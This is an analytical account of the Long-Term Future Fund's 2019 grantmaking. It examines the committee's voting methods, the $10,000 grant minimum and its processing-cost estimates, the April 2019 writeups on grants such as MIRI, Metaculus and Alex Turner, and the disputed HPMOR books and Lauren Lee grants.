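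Under the second method each manager controls 15% of the budget, or $30,000. Manager A can spend all of it on the research, and the project goes ahead unless D or E feels strongly enough to veto it. If the other four managers also spend their shares on personal favourites, only $50,000 is left for the workshop and everything else on the five 45% lists, which hold proposals worth up to $450,000. The workshop could still be funded if enough managers include it, but mild approval from all of them no longer ranks it near the top.

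The veto gives more power to opponents as well. A project with four scores of +4 and one of −5 has a total of +11, so the objector would lose under the first method but could strike the project from a colleague's discretionary list under the second. A single manager could therefore get a strange project funded, provided nobody else thought it was dangerous. This suits a fund whose managers worry about doing harm but also want to back ideas that most people would pass over.

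The two methods gave roughly the same list. The second, which the committee adopted for its final recommendations, added one grant and dropped another. This similarity does not show that the choice of method hardly matters, because the same people applied the second method to the same applications after weeks of calls in which their views had already moved closer together. A fairer test would have had them draw up both lists before they talked.

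Habryka also worried that any single committee was likely to miss many good opportunities, so he liked the idea of separate funders looking through the same applications, as long as they warned each other about possible harm. He thought a group needed at least three people to catch the dangers in a proposal, and that a group of six or more would probably do better as two independent teams.

### The $10,000 minimum

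The committee did not vote on the merits of some applications because they asked for less than $10,000. Habryka had mentioned this limit in December, when he said that EA Grants was better placed to make small grants to individuals. But EA Grants was little help to these applicants in early 2019 because it did not hold its expected round. The fund also hadn't applied the limit consistently, since it had just given about $4,500 to the meeting at NeurIPS.

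After the April recommendations came out, Habryka defended the minimum by pointing to the cost of processing a grant. He guessed that CEA spent about $2,000 on each one, mostly in staff time, and another commenter was surprised that it was so high. Habryka then showed how he had got there. He assumed that one full-time person and half of another handled the work. Each could have earned $150,000 a year elsewhere, and each lost 30% of a $60,000 CEA salary in tax. He counted both amounts as money lost to people in the movement:

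($150,000 + 0.3 × $60,000) × 1.5 = $252,000 a year

EA Funds made fewer than 100 grants a year, so the cost came to between $2,000 and $3,000 each.

This version corrected Habryka's first total of $295,000, after a reader noticed that his figures gave $315,000. Another reader argued that when someone leaves a well-paid job to work at CEA, the movement loses only the part of their salary they would have donated. If that was a tenth, the yearly cost was ($15,000 + $60,000) × 1.5, or $112,500. Habryka still preferred to count everything that people in the movement would have earned, but he agreed that the salary CEA paid them should not count as a loss, apart from the tax, and lowered his estimate to $252,000.

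He also pointed out that this was an average, and that one more grant would cost less, perhaps $1,000 to $2,000. A commenter with a professional interest in money transfers calculated that this still meant 12 to 24 hours per grant, which seemed a lot for exchanging bank details, moving money and keeping accounts. Sam Deere's later figure of $750 suggests the doubters were right, though Habryka's estimate also left out the managers' own time. A donor had raised that cost in December, calculating that if five managers each worked 150 hours a year at $300 an hour, their time would be worth $225,000, perhaps a quarter of what the fund gave away.

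Even if every grant cost $2,000 to process, it would be hard to justify a $10,000 minimum on that basis. One commenter argued that a grant is worth making whenever its benefit exceeds the grant plus the cost of processing it. On this reckoning, a $5,000 grant costs $7,000, so it has to do 40% more good per dollar granted than if processing were free, while a $10,000 grant has to do 20% more. People in effective altruism generally believe that some projects do many times as much good as others, which would easily outweigh that difference. The commenter thought processing costs could justify a fixed minimum of about $2,000 at most, and suggested that the managers instead add $2,000 to the cost of every grant when comparing them.

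Another commenter worried that this would give the managers one more reason to reject applicants they didn't know, who were already harder to assess. The managers might spend extra time deciding whether a small grant was worthwhile. The first commenter replied that adding the same $2,000 each time would take almost no effort.

The minimum also encouraged people to ask for more than they needed. One reader found it odd that $10,000 should be easier to get than $1,000, and expected applicants to inflate their requests. Someone who needed $4,000 would be turned away unless they thought of a way to spend $10,000. If they then got the grant, the fund would pay an extra $6,000 and CEA would still have to process it. The rule saved CEA's time only when people with small projects gave up. No one seems to have checked how many applicants raised their requests to qualify. In 2021, EA Funds cut the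 minimum to $1,000.

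## April 2019: what the long writeups said

From the almost 100 applications in its spring round, the committee recommended 23 grants totalling $923,150, about three quarters of the money it had available. The Long-Term Future Fund posted the list on the EA Forum with an explanation of every grant. Some of the projects would fit more than one row of this table, but one reasonable way to divide the money is:

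| Kind of project | Number | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual researchers | 9 | $270,000 | 29% |
| Established organisations (CFAR, MIRI, Ought) | 3 | $250,000 | 27% |
| Community building and events | 6 | $169,150 | 18% |
| Forecasting tools | 3 | $167,000 | 18% |
| Outreach | 2 | $67,000 | 7% |
| Total | 23 | $923,150 | |

Every row except the second is for individuals and small projects. Together these rows total $673,150, or 73% of the round. In November the managers had thought 60% of the fund's money should go to established organisations, so this round roughly reversed their plan. The median grant was $30,000.

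The community projects included Kocherga, a Moscow café run by Vyacheslav Matyuhin's team, where customers pay for their time instead of their drinks and about 100 people a week came to events on rationality. The AI Safety Camp, which puts new researchers into groups to work on a question online for several weeks and then in person for nine days, was preparing its third event, near Madrid. Tessa Alexanian was organising a one-day meeting on biological risk for the San Francisco Bay Area's biotech industry and amateur biologists. Orpheus Lummis, who had run the meeting at NeurIPS that the fund supported in November, received the smallest grant, $10,000, to study machine learning before starting a doctorate.

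### Who wrote the explanations

The manager keenest on a grant usually wrote its explanation, if they had time. Oliver Habryka wrote 15, covering $649,000, or 70% of the money. Matt Wage wrote four, Alex Zhu three and Helen Toner one. Matt Fallshaw, the chair, wrote none. Readers therefore usually heard about a grant from its strongest supporter. They did not see the managers' scores or learn what the less enthusiastic managers had thought.

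Toner wrote a single paragraph, about a two-day workshop in Europe for people considering careers in AI governance. She agreed with the organisers that the field was immature and hard to enter, and thought their plan would help. She didn't discuss whether they had run anything like it before.

Wage relied mostly on referees he did not name. Shahar Avin wanted to hire a research assistant and expand his role-playing exercises about the future of AI. Wage thought well of Avin's past work, linked to one report, and said several people the managers trusted had recommended him. Lucius Caviola planned to spend two years at Harvard studying the psychology of effective altruism and longtermism, and the only evidence Wage gave about him was that an academic the managers trusted "had a positive impression of him". Readers could look up Avin's report or confirm that Caviola was going to Harvard, but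 they could not find out who had vouched for either of them or how strongly. In his paragraph on the biological risk meeting, Wage did not assess Alexanian or the plan, though the managers had put her in touch with people who could help.

For Ought, Wage mainly repeated the November explanation, including that the grant was small because Ought was shorter of staff than of money. The grant had since grown from $10,000 to $50,000. Wage's one new reason was that Ought got nearly all its money from two sources and wanted more sources. When a commenter asked why about $15,000 would not have been enough, Habryka, who had little involvement in the grant, suggested asking Wage.

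Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three people doing "deconfusion" research, which tries to make vague ideas clear enough to reason about. Nikhil Kunapuli was looking to biology for ideas about how an AI system could explore safely or cope with unfamiliar conditions. Kunapuli wrote in the application that most mutations neither kill the organism nor wreck its ecosystem, which is surprising given how complicated both are. Anand Srinivasan, Zhu's former business partner, wanted researchers to be able to prove what a particular AI system can and cannot represent. For example, the program AlphaGo can represent patterns on a Go board and sequences of moves, but not a plan for taking over the world. David Girardo was using neuroscience and several branches of mathematics to look for the basic elements from which a mind could build abstract concepts.

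Zhu supported them for almost word for word the same reasons. Each had promising research directions ("very promising" in Girardo's case), Zhu learned a lot about AI safety from every conversation with him, and researchers at MIRI would assess the quality of his work. Girardo also had a recommendation from a MIRI researcher, whom Zhu named. Zhu described the applicants' ideas at greater length than Wage or Toner did, but gave readers little reason to think the ideas would work. MIRI's assessments could have given donors something to check later, but Zhu set no date for them and did not promise to publish them.

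Habryka thought funders in effective altruism gave too little feedback, both to people they funded and to people they turned down. He therefore tried to explain what had persuaded him and what his biggest doubts were. He believed some grants could be defended more easily in public with other arguments, but he wanted to describe the reasoning behind his decisions. He apologised in advance that some of it would be hard to follow.

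Habryka wrote that the grant to Lummis was probably the recommendation he felt least confident about. He didn't know Lummis well, had not looked into the favourable reviews he'd received, and would have arranged a conversation if he'd had even slightly more time. He accepted less checking than usual because the grant was small and seemed unlikely to do harm.

Admissions like these made Habryka's writeups easier to criticise than Wage's, but also more useful to donors. If a manager publishes only the most defensible arguments for a grant, donors can't use them to predict the manager's next decision. Readers could also correct Habryka's specific claims, which they couldn't do with Wage's references to people the managers trusted. Eli Tyre received $30,000 for various small community projects, and Habryka praised him for facilitating a three-day conversation between two prominent AI researchers.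 Tyre replied that three other people had also facilitated it, and Habryka changed the text.

### Alex Turner's way of working

Alex Turner was a third-year doctoral student in computer science who supported himself by teaching and wanted more time for AI alignment. He studied impact measures, which are ways of keeping an AI system from changing the world more than its task requires. In his application, he gave the example of a system built to make as many paperclips as possible. With a good impact measure, it would make only a few thousand. Turner's own method, Attainable Utility Preservation, penalises a system for actions that change how well it could achieve other goals.

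Habryka recommended $30,000, mainly because he admired how Turner had entered the field. Turner had worked through many mathematics textbooks, reviewed them on LessWrong, and asked readers early on what he should study. He had started on open problems long before finishing the usual recommended reading. He wrote up his ideas clearly, and had quickly produced new results and begun working with DeepMind's safety team. Habryka wanted many others to follow the same path.

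He had much less confidence in the research it had led Turner to pursue, on impact measures. He thought this work was very unlikely to make much progress on the central problems of alignment, and several researchers he'd spoken to agreed. He also worried that a grant could draw attention away from better approaches and bring doubtful philosophical assumptions into the field. He still recommended the grant because other researchers whose judgment he trusted were excited about the work. Without their enthusiasm, he wrote, he would probably have recommended a smaller grant or none.

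This grant differed considerably from the "model-driven granting" Habryka had described in December. Turner was capable but worked from assumptions Habryka didn't share. He got the grant because Habryka gave more weight to other people's views of alignment research than to his own, explaining that he didn't spend enough time on the subject to trust his own view over theirs.

Habryka acknowledged that his praise and his doubts conflicted somewhat. If Turner's working habits were as good as Habryka believed, then their leading him to impact measures was some evidence that the subject was worth studying, though the habits deserved a little less credit if it was a dead end. Habryka may have been right to defer to specialists at that point, but the grant then depended on opinions that donors couldn't examine.

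Readers could check most of what Habryka wrote about Turner's habits, because the textbook reviews and early drafts were on LessWrong. The technical ideas were also public, for anyone able to follow them. But Habryka did not name the researchers who supported or doubted the work, or say how many were on each side.

### Projects that needed an audience

Metaculus is a website where people estimate the probability of future events. By its own count, it had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions on over 1,000 questions. Anthony Aguirre applied for $150,000 to expand it. Part of the money would pay for private messages, private groups and a way to follow other forecasters. A more ambitious feature would let users link questions. They could record, for instance, that one event can happen only if another does, and a change in the forecast for one could then change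 the forecast for the other.

Habryka thought Metaculus had provided a valuable service for several years and had been generous in helping organisations that work on extinction risks. But nobody worked on it full-time. He thought projects like this go much better when one person can work on them full-time, and he expected Metaculus to struggle without someone in that role. He also worried that it was competing with the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting group with far more people and money. He recommended $70,000, partly so that Metaculus could hire a leader, and said he might strongly support paying the full amount if it found someone competent.

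It's unclear whether $70,000 was enough for that purpose. At the $60,000 salary Habryka assumed when he estimated CEA's costs, the grant would pay one person for about a year and leave very little for the planned software. A good programmer would probably have cost more. Habryka was reluctant to give the full amount before Metaculus had a leader, but a smaller grant made it harder to hire one. The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2020* (2020) lists another $65,000 for Aguirre to support Metaculus, which brought the total to $135,000, close to what he had first requested.

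In the same round, Ozzie Gooen received the full $70,000 he requested to hire an engineer for Foretold, a forecasting application that handles entire probability distributions. Habryka warned that it is very hard to get people to use such tools. Gooen's previous product, Guesstimate, was well made but had attracted few users, and a team led by Fallshaw had the same trouble with PredictionBook, a prediction website. Metaculus already had thousands of users but received less than half of its request. This suggests that Habryka cared more about who ran a project than about how many people used it. He knew Gooen and rated his judgment highly, but did not know Aguirre well.

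Readers could see how active Metaculus was, and Aguirre could have objected if somebody was working on it full-time. Readers had less evidence for the rule that such projects need one dedicated leader. Habryka presented the rule as his own model, didn't compare projects with and without such a leader, and admitted that he hadn't investigated Metaculus thoroughly.

One commenter asked why a charity was making grants to forecasting companies when it could invest in them. Gooen replied that only Metaculus was a company. He did not want to turn his own work into a business, because in his experience the need for profit pushes experimental and charitable aims aside. He had considered selling Guesstimate and concluded that the versions most likely to sell, such as a tool for real estate, would be nearly useless to effective altruists. Habryka added that it would be legally awkward for the fund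 to own part of someone's organisation, and he wasn't sure charity law allowed it.

Habryka recommended $39,000 for Robert Miles to continue making videos explaining AI alignment. Videos on Miles's own YouTube channel averaged about 20,000 views, and those he made for Computerphile, a popular computer science channel, often passed 100,000. Habryka liked that Miles presented alignment as a set of technical problems and avoided turning it into a political quarrel. He also knew of nobody else in the field who had put serious effort into learning to make videos. In the previous round, Miles had applied for money to make videos with a group called RAISE. Habryka was sceptical of RAISE's product and preferred Miles to make his own videos, but left him free to keep working with the group.

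A commenter thought the fund's managers or MIRI could do the same job quickly for much less. Others disagreed, including a CEA employee who pointed out that good scripts, a good screen presence and a large audience are all hard to get. Another reader called $39,000 for a year of such work "a bit of a steal". A later commenter called the videos unsuccessful, which anyone could disprove by looking at the view counts. Those counts made this one of the easiest grants to check, but Miles wanted to interest technically minded young people in working on AI safety, and they don't measure how many of them went on to do so.

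### Paying for time between jobs

The list said Tegan McCaslin's $30,000 grant was for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Her application proposed questions such as how much computation evolution used to produce intelligence and how the abilities of AI systems compare with those of insects. The research was not why Habryka recommended the grant. He had read a small amount of her work and thought it promising and thorough, but he said this brief assessment had not decided his recommendation.

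McCaslin had recently left AI Impacts, a group that studies how AI is likely to develop, and was looking for her next job. Habryka gave two reasons for supporting her in the meantime. The first was that finding a new place for somebody people already know and trust is easier than bringing in an equally skilled outsider, who might need a few years to understand the community and earn that trust. He attributed a rough version of this advice to the start-up investor Y Combinator. The second was that organisations in the field had paid low salaries for years, so people who left a job often had little saved and had to look for any income at all. He thought it would be better for them to work out what had gone wrong and try working with several organisations.

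Neither reason depends much on McCaslin's research. Both would apply to almost any competent person in the network who was between jobs, and Habryka did not explain why the fund should support her and not others in the same position. People also came to object to the preference for those already in the network. Still, a donor who read only the one-line description would have misunderstood what the money was for, and the longer explanation gave readers enough information to object.

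Readers could read McCaslin's published work and decide whether they agreed that it was careful, but they could not check how much other people trusted her or how much she needed the money. If she applied again in six months to continue the research alone, Habryka planned to spend much more time reading her work and asking how she had chosen her questions.

A commenter discussing a similar grant proposed a cheaper way to help people between jobs. Many effective altruists delay donations by keeping savings in case they lose their income, then never need the money. If a central fund promised to support the few who needed help, everyone else could give sooner. The commenter suggested using the EA Hotel, a house in Blackpool, England, that offered free accommodation to people working on effective altruist projects. It cost about $7,500 per person per year, so $30,000 would have paid for four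 years there. The comparison isn't quite fair, because the grant let McCaslin live wherever she could best look for work, and the commenter conceded that such insurance might encourage people to rely on it. Still, the managers had alternatives to choosing individuals one at a time.

### Why MIRI got only $50,000

Habryka's writeup on MIRI was one of his most enthusiastic. He compared its aim, a basic theory of intelligent agents, to the work of Alan Turing and Claude Shannon. As evidence of progress, he cited a method MIRI had discovered for assigning reasonable probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone can prove them. He admired its core staff for working on alignment when the work brought neither money nor status, and took this as a strong sign of integrity. He also listed MIRI's prominent funders and advisers, and rated its operations staff as the most competent he had dealt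 with.

The mathematical method and the list of funders were public. Habryka based his ranking of the operations staff on his own dealings with them, and his faith in their integrity was largely based on those dealings too. He believed that if MIRI did something strange and he couldn't see why, MIRI would often turn out to be right. This may be true of some organisations, but it is an argument for supporting whatever MIRI decides to do, and it is of little use to a donor who doesn't share his trust.

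Habryka recommended only $50,000 because MIRI's finances were solid. Funders in effective altruism usually ask whether an organisation has room for more funding, meaning whether it could make good use of more money. Once a group can afford the researchers it needs, another donation might only add to its reserves. Habryka thought this test had helped the movement start many small organisations, but he was no longer sure it was right.

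He doubted this because he thought impact probably followed a heavy-tailed distribution, in which a few projects do far more good than the rest. He also thought much of a project's value came from things that stay the same as it grows, such as its core staff, its general philosophy and the problem it has chosen. If so, even after one of the best projects had met its most urgent needs, an extra dollar for it could do more good than the first dollar for an ordinary project.

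Habryka gave three reasons for caution. A funder has to be able to recognise the best groups, and he found it hard to know how wrong he might be about them. Funding many groups can also help a funder learn which approaches work. Too much money can damage a group by leading it to hire too fast, lose focus or attract people who want the money for themselves.

A lot can depend on recognising the best groups. Suppose, as an invented example, that the good groups do per dollar follows a log-normal distribution, the kind Habryka thought most likely, and that its natural logarithm has a standard deviation of 1.5. A group at the 99th percentile then does about 33 times as much good per dollar as the median group, since e^(2.33 × 1.5) ≈ 33. Even if another dollar for that group does only a tenth as much good as its first, it still does over three times as much as the median group's first dollar.

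If the funder's errors vary as widely as the real differences between groups, some of the groups with very high ratings will have been lucky. On average, a group rated at the 99th percentile will then do only about 12 times as much good per dollar as one rated in the middle. If the higher-rated group already has plenty of money, and the good it does per extra dollar again falls to a tenth, its advantage is about 1.2 to 1, and there is hardly any reason to prefer it.

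Neither way of thinking leads naturally to $50,000. If MIRI had little use for more money, the fund could have given the $50,000 to smaller projects. In the comments, Habryka estimated that the next applications in line would be at most 20% less valuable than the weakest ones the fund supported. If MIRI was so much better than everyone else that this didn't matter, it should have received far more. The amount looks like a compromise by someone who hadn't made up his mind. Habryka himself said he was confused about the value of giving MIRI more and planned to think about it before the next round.

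### Which grants would nobody else have made?

Many readers were delighted with the report. One found it "more transparent and informative than a typical GiveWell report". Another disagreed with some of the grants but thought significantly better of the fund after reading the explanations. A third said the movement couldn't have assembled such a strong set of grants a couple of years earlier. A fourth was more confident that the fund would support small projects that individual donors would struggle to find.

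The comparison with GiveWell is fair if it refers to how openly Habryka discussed his doubts. But GiveWell's recommendations rest largely on trials and cost estimates that outsiders can examine, and these grants had almost nothing comparable. Even so, Habryka's writeups, unlike Wage's, came much closer than anything the fund had published before to giving readers reasoning they could judge for themselves.

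One commenter tried to measure the improvement by counting the recommendations that neither individual donors nor larger funders would have found or paid for without the fund. The commenter left out CFAR, MIRI and Ought and counted the other 20 of the 23, worth $673,150. In one place the commenter gives this total as $723,150 and the three organisations' share as $200,000, but their grants add up to $250,000.

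The audit also gave a cautious estimate, which left out another four recommendations worth $138,000 because several commenters had criticised them. That reduced the total to $535,150, or 58% of the money. Excluding them doesn't make this a better estimate of how many grants depended on the fund, because a project that many people dislike is probably less likely to find another funder. Some of the four may have depended on the fund more than the rest did.

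The commenter simply assumed that nobody else would have supported the other 20. The size of the grants makes this plausible for large foundations. According to *Latest EA Updates for April 2019* (2019), Open Philanthropy had made 25 grants so far that year, worth almost $120 million in total. The average was nearly $4.8 million, about 120 times the fund's average of $40,000. A foundation working on that scale was unlikely to go looking for somebody who needed $10,000 to study. But the fund's applicants also had smaller funders to turn to, and at least five of the 20 had already interested one or soon would:

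| Recommendation | Amount | Other source of money |
|---|---|---|
| Lucius Caviola, research at Harvard | $50,000 | The EA Meta Fund, the successor to Beckstead's community fund, shared the cost |
| Mikhail Yagudin, copies of HPMOR | $28,000 | A private donor paid |
| Jacob L., forecasting for AI researchers | $27,000 | EA Grants and BERI had already supported the project |
| AI Safety Camp | $25,000 | EA Grants had considered a grant |
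| Lauren Lee, work on burnout | $20,000 | A private donor paid |

Taking these out leaves 15 recommendations worth $523,150, or 57% of the money. Jacob L. had turned to the fund only because of logistical problems with other funders, and Habryka did not assess that project in detail because others had already done so. The managers and the head of EA Grants had agreed that the fund should be the one to support the camp. According to EA Funds, private donors paid for both recommendations that CEA did not approve.

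The real number could be higher or lower than 15. Another funder's interest doesn't guarantee a grant, and EA Grants was not dependable in 2019. The private donor who supported Lee knew about the application to the fund, so the fund may have helped even though it never paid. In the other direction, one commenter had considered donating to Miles directly and was glad that the fund had done it instead. Turner already had an income from teaching, so the grant gave him more time for research that he would probably have continued anyway. Kocherga is better evidence for the audit, because the EA Meta Fund had turned it down before the Long-Term Future Fund funded it.

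The following round had similar cases. The Long-Term Future Fund's *August 2019* (2019) lists applicants whom the managers recommended but the fund did not pay, because they had found money elsewhere or moved on to another project. One was CFAR, which had been recommended for $150,000.

The audit described the fund as a kind of index fund, and another reader asked whether it meant a venture capital fund. The distinction matters because an index fund buys a little of everything in a market, while the managers had picked fewer than a quarter of the applications. Investors judge a venture fund by how its choices perform, and the audit recommended that the managers follow up with recipients and publish what they learned. When another reader made a similar request, Habryka said the managers didn't have the time. For the moment, he expected to look closely at how a grant had gone only when the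 recipient applied for another.

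## Spring 2019: two disputed recommendations that were not paid

The managers recommended grants worth $923,150 in spring 2019, and CEA paid $875,150. Two unpaid recommendations account for the $48,000 difference. One was $28,000 for Mikhail Yagudin to give copies of a Harry Potter fan novel to young mathematicians. The other was $20,000 for Lauren Lee to work on preventing burnout and raising productivity among effective altruists and people trying to prevent human extinction.

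EA Funds lists both as recommendations that CEA did not approve, which is a little misleading about the books. A private donor decided to pay for them while CEA was still considering the grant, so CEA never refused it. CEA refused Lee's grant twice. Her first request didn't meet the legal requirements for grants to individuals. The managers recommended a revised version in the next round, and CEA declined it as outside the fund's "historical scope". A private donor who knew about the application then funded her.

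The managers published their list before CEA had checked it, and Habryka guessed that one or two grants would not be feasible. Readers therefore argued at length about two grants that the fund never made.

### Prizes for 650 young mathematicians

*Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) is a novel by Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI in which Harry has had a scientific upbringing and investigates magic by experiment. It is free to read online and runs to about 2,000 pages in print.

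Yagudin applied on behalf of a group called EA Russia. The organisers of two competitions for school students had agreed to hand out the book as a prize: the 2019 European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad in Kyiv, with about 200 contestants, and the 2020 International Mathematical Olympiad in St Petersburg, with about 450. The grant's title mentioned "winners", but Habryka later explained that everyone who qualified to compete would receive a set. Yagudin also hoped to include a leaflet made by CFAR.

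The request came to $43 for each of the 650 sets. Yagudin called that an upper limit, since he hadn't known what printing would cost when he applied. He later expected a set of four hardcover volumes to cost $34 to $40 for Kyiv, and less for the larger St Petersburg order. At those prices, the whole project would cost no more than $26,000.

### Habryka's case

In the Long-Term Future Fund's report, Habryka divided the question into three: how the book affects its readers, whether olympiad contestants are a good audience for it, and whether the team could carry out the plan.

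He based his answer to the first partly on people he knew. He wrote that a substantial number of the community's leading members had joined after feeling a deep connection to the book, and that they gave it much of the credit for how they approached the long-term future. These members included some of the round's grantees and some of the people choosing the grants.

Habryka also thought the book taught readers by keeping them for a long time inside the heads of characters who form a hypothesis, make a prediction and drop the hypothesis when the prediction fails. Real science, such as research on biases in human judgment, shapes the plot, and the characters need it to decide what to do. Yudkowsky wrote the story so that readers could work out what was going on before the end, and many had done so with the methods the book teaches. Habryka thought this trained people to treat the world as something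 they could understand.

The people he knew were a skewed sample of the book's readers, because they had all ended up in his community. By his own account, hundreds of thousands of people had read the book, and presumably most of them never got involved in effective altruism. Suppose, as an invented example, that it had led 300 out of 300,000 readers to work on the long-term future. At that rate, 650 sets would lead 0.65 people to do so, or one for every $43,000. If olympiad contestants were ten times as likely to respond, the cost would drop to about $4,300 per person, far less than the $30,000 the fund was paying to support a single researcher. The grant could be poor or excellent depending on how much more likely contestants were to respond than other readers.

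Habryka thought the olympiad contestants were very promising. Olympiads select strongly for intelligence, and to some extent for conscientiousness and creativity, and the contestants hadn't yet made big commitments such as choosing a university. He had also attended events run by SPARC, a summer programme on reasoning for mathematically gifted teenagers, and found the participants altruistic, helpful and ambitious. A supporter of the grant cited research by Agarwal and Gaule, who found that gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad were 50 times as likely to win a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, as people with doctorates from the top ten American departments. This is striking evidence of talent, but it covers only gold medallists and doesn't show whether such people would take an interest in the long-term future.

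Someone else asked why Habryka had chosen mathematics rather than science or engineering. He replied that SPARC and its European counterpart, ESPR, could follow up with mathematicians who liked the book, while other competitions had nothing similar. He was considering giving books to those competitions too, but wanted to see how the first gifts went.

He had least to say about the team. He didn't know Yagudin and had received no strong endorsement of him, which he called "the weakest link in the argument". He was reassured that Yagudin was working with SPARC, which gave similar books to similar students, and with the people who had distributed more than 7,000 printed copies in Russia.

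The first link looks weaker than the third. Printing books and delivering them to two organisers is fairly simple, and a failure would be visible. Nobody had a comparable way to tell how much the book had changed its readers.

### Was there a better book?

A commenter called Morgan wrote the most thorough criticism. Morgan asked why the contestants should be given HPMOR, a novel that barely mentions effective altruism, if the aim was to interest them in it. Morgan argued that *The Life You Can Save*, by the philosopher Peter Singer, was more relevant and much cheaper, and that a link to Singer's talk on the subject would cost nothing. Morgan saw no evidence that HPMOR would do more good than these, and thought a movement that promised "evidence and careful analysis" should have some evidence before spending $28,000.

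Yagudin answered that the other books weren't a realistic option. The organisers he approached had read HPMOR, and he thought this was an important reason they were willing to give out anything at all. Habryka added that he would have been much less enthusiastic about a project that bypassed the organisers. This is a good reason to choose HPMOR for these two events, though the fund could still have spent the money on something other than books.

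Another commenter rejected the aim that Morgan had assumed, writing that nobody should be trying to persuade olympiad contestants to join effective altruism. The commenter thought it would be better for them to think well, independently and about the long term, even if they concluded that the movement had major flaws. Habryka agreed. He thought trying to persuade young high-school students to join would be "actively bad", and that the books Morgan preferred would look like recruitment material.

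The principle is sound, but it fits poorly with how he and Yagudin had justified the grant. The application said the gift would let effective altruist or rationalist communities make "initial contact" with about 650 gifted students. Habryka's first piece of evidence for the book was that it had brought people into the community. When Morgan complained that the novel had little to do with effective altruism, Yagudin said he hoped the leaflet and the two summer programmes would make up for that. Habryka also saw some value in showing the contestants that a community concerned with the long-term future existed. The organisers had experience of protecting minors, and giving someone a good novel and mentioning a summer school is very mild, but it is still recruitment of a sort.

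Morgan and Habryka also disagreed about what a donor is entitled to. Morgan wanted evidence that outsiders could check or, failing that, strong reasoning. Habryka believed a grantmaker should fund whatever seems most effective, including things that are hard to justify to strangers, and then work hard to explain why. He pointed out that his explanation of this grant was among the three longest he had written that spring. He expected it to make sense to people who knew the field but not necessarily to convince an independent observer, and it did not convince Morgan, who was close to being one.

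### Clever readers and heavy books

Morgan also doubted that people who excel at mathematics olympiads need lessons in reasoning. Ben Pace replied that there are many levels of skill, and that politicians and the founders of AI companies seek advice from the philosopher Nick Bostrom because he reasons at a higher level than a typical olympiad contestant. Pace had known students at Oxford who computed very well but couldn't apply the mathematics, or even explain precisely what they had done. He thought the books were one of the safest bets on the list. Habryka said he had seen at SPARC that strong contestants lacked some of the skills the novel teaches. He also thought a few outstanding people produce most intellectual progress, so even a small improvement in their judgment could matter a lot.

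They had a good answer to the claim that these students had nothing left to learn, which was that solving a set problem in an exam is a different skill from deciding which problem matters. Habryka's time at SPARC doesn't show whether the students would learn the second skill from a novel, because SPARC teaches in person.

Several readers who liked the idea worried about the size of the gift. One estimated that a set would weigh two kilograms and said it would be a nuisance to receive without asking for it. CFAR gave out a small book of the first 17 chapters at its workshops, and some commenters thought teenagers would be more likely to start the small book and then continue online.

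Habryka guessed that a full set cost about $30 more than a booklet and made a much better impression. He thought that an olympiad prize should look like a prize, and that people can lend books to their friends. He had lent his own printed copy to at least five people, and perhaps one of them would have read the story if given a link or a few chapters. He had less success with booklets. He admitted the choice was close.

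An extra $30 for each of 650 people is $19,500, about 70% of the grant, so most of the money depended on a choice that Habryka considered a close call. One commenter suggested splitting the story into six volumes, sending the first two or three, and offering to post the rest to anyone who wrote in. That would have saved money and told the fund how many people wanted to keep reading. Yagudin had no time to change anything for Kyiv, but promised to consider the suggestions for St Petersburg.

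Habryka also said that the novel was already fairly well known among olympiad contestants. He meant this as reassurance that the book wouldn't shock anyone, but its familiarity also reduced the likely benefit, since some of the students who would enjoy it most had probably already found it.

### Reputation, promises and newcomers

Some readers worried that the gift would embarrass effective altruism, because HPMOR is fan fiction that some people think is badly written, and a contestant who disliked it might think less of the movement. Habryka replied that the organisers were keen to give it out and that the books would have no significant connection to effective altruism. He thought that, at worst, some people would dislike the novel or CFAR, though he had a vague feeling that something stranger might go wrong.

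Yagudin was also aware of the risk to effective altruism's reputation, so he hadn't approached the organisers as an effective altruist. But the fund then posted the plan, which named EA Russia, on a public website where any organiser, parent or journalist could find it. One commenter saw this problem more clearly than Habryka did, and argued that the danger came less from the books than from publishing the grant, so the fund should make such a grant privately or not at all. Habryka's reply about the recipients was reasonable, but it didn't address the publicity. Still, keeping grants secret would have been a bad solution for a fund whose donors had spent two years asking how it used their money.

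Morgan found it "deeply unsettling" that EA Russia had made oral agreements before it had the money. Morgan added that if EA Russia already had another source of money, the fund's $28,000 would only free up that money for something else. Yagudin said the application had been unclear. He had asked the organisers whether they would like the books if he found a sponsor, and had promised them nothing, which fully answers the complaint about promises. Habryka said that without the grant there would probably be no books, so the grant would not displace other money. But another donor did come forward, though perhaps only because the fund had recommended the project.

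Finally, Morgan objected that introductory material on effective altruism recommended EA Funds to newcomers as a good default for their donations, and thought they would be dismayed to find this grant there. Habryka guessed that most donors wanted the managers to feel free to take risks, though he wasn't confident of it. He pointed out that the fund's page listed a preference for established organisations as the first reason not to donate. He conceded that this wasn't quite a warning about risk, and offered to suggest better wording to the other managers.

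The same passage had caused trouble for Beckstead in 2018, and it described both managers' grants poorly. Someone could read it, be happy to support new organisations, and still be astonished by a grant for 650 sets of Harry Potter fan fiction. Morgan was right about that, and Habryka's long explanations only partly solved the problem, because a newcomer had to find them first.

### Time for a former instructor

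Lauren Lee had spent about two years as an instructor at CFAR, and asked for money to spend a year thinking about rationality and trying out new projects. She wanted to help people become more dependable, by which she meant keeping commitments and doing difficult things even when they had incentives not to. She thought that many people working on AI risk in the Bay Area relied on others to tell them what to do and why, and wanted to help them examine their own reasons. She also planned to work with individuals and organisations to prevent burnout.

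Habryka mainly argued, as he had for Tegan McCaslin in the same round, that people who leave poorly paid jobs in the field need support while they work out what to do next. He thought higher salaries would be a better solution, but he didn't expect them soon. He also hoped that Lee would write up what she had learned about teaching rationality so that others could build on it.

He didn't know her well enough to judge the quality of that work and relied on people he trusted, including Zhu. He would probably not support a renewal without an exciting new project, and thought she should aim to do work that people in the community would themselves pay for.

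Habryka's reasons for recommending the grant had little to do with its stated purpose. He expected burnout to remain common for a long time, because people were attempting very hard things with little feedback, few good managers and not much money or status even if they succeeded. He was glad for people to work on the problem but didn't think anyone could eliminate it. A commenter made a stronger argument for Lee's project than Habryka had, replying that if burnout was so common, reducing it should be extremely valuable, and that people could work on each of the causes Habryka listed, for instance by training better managers.

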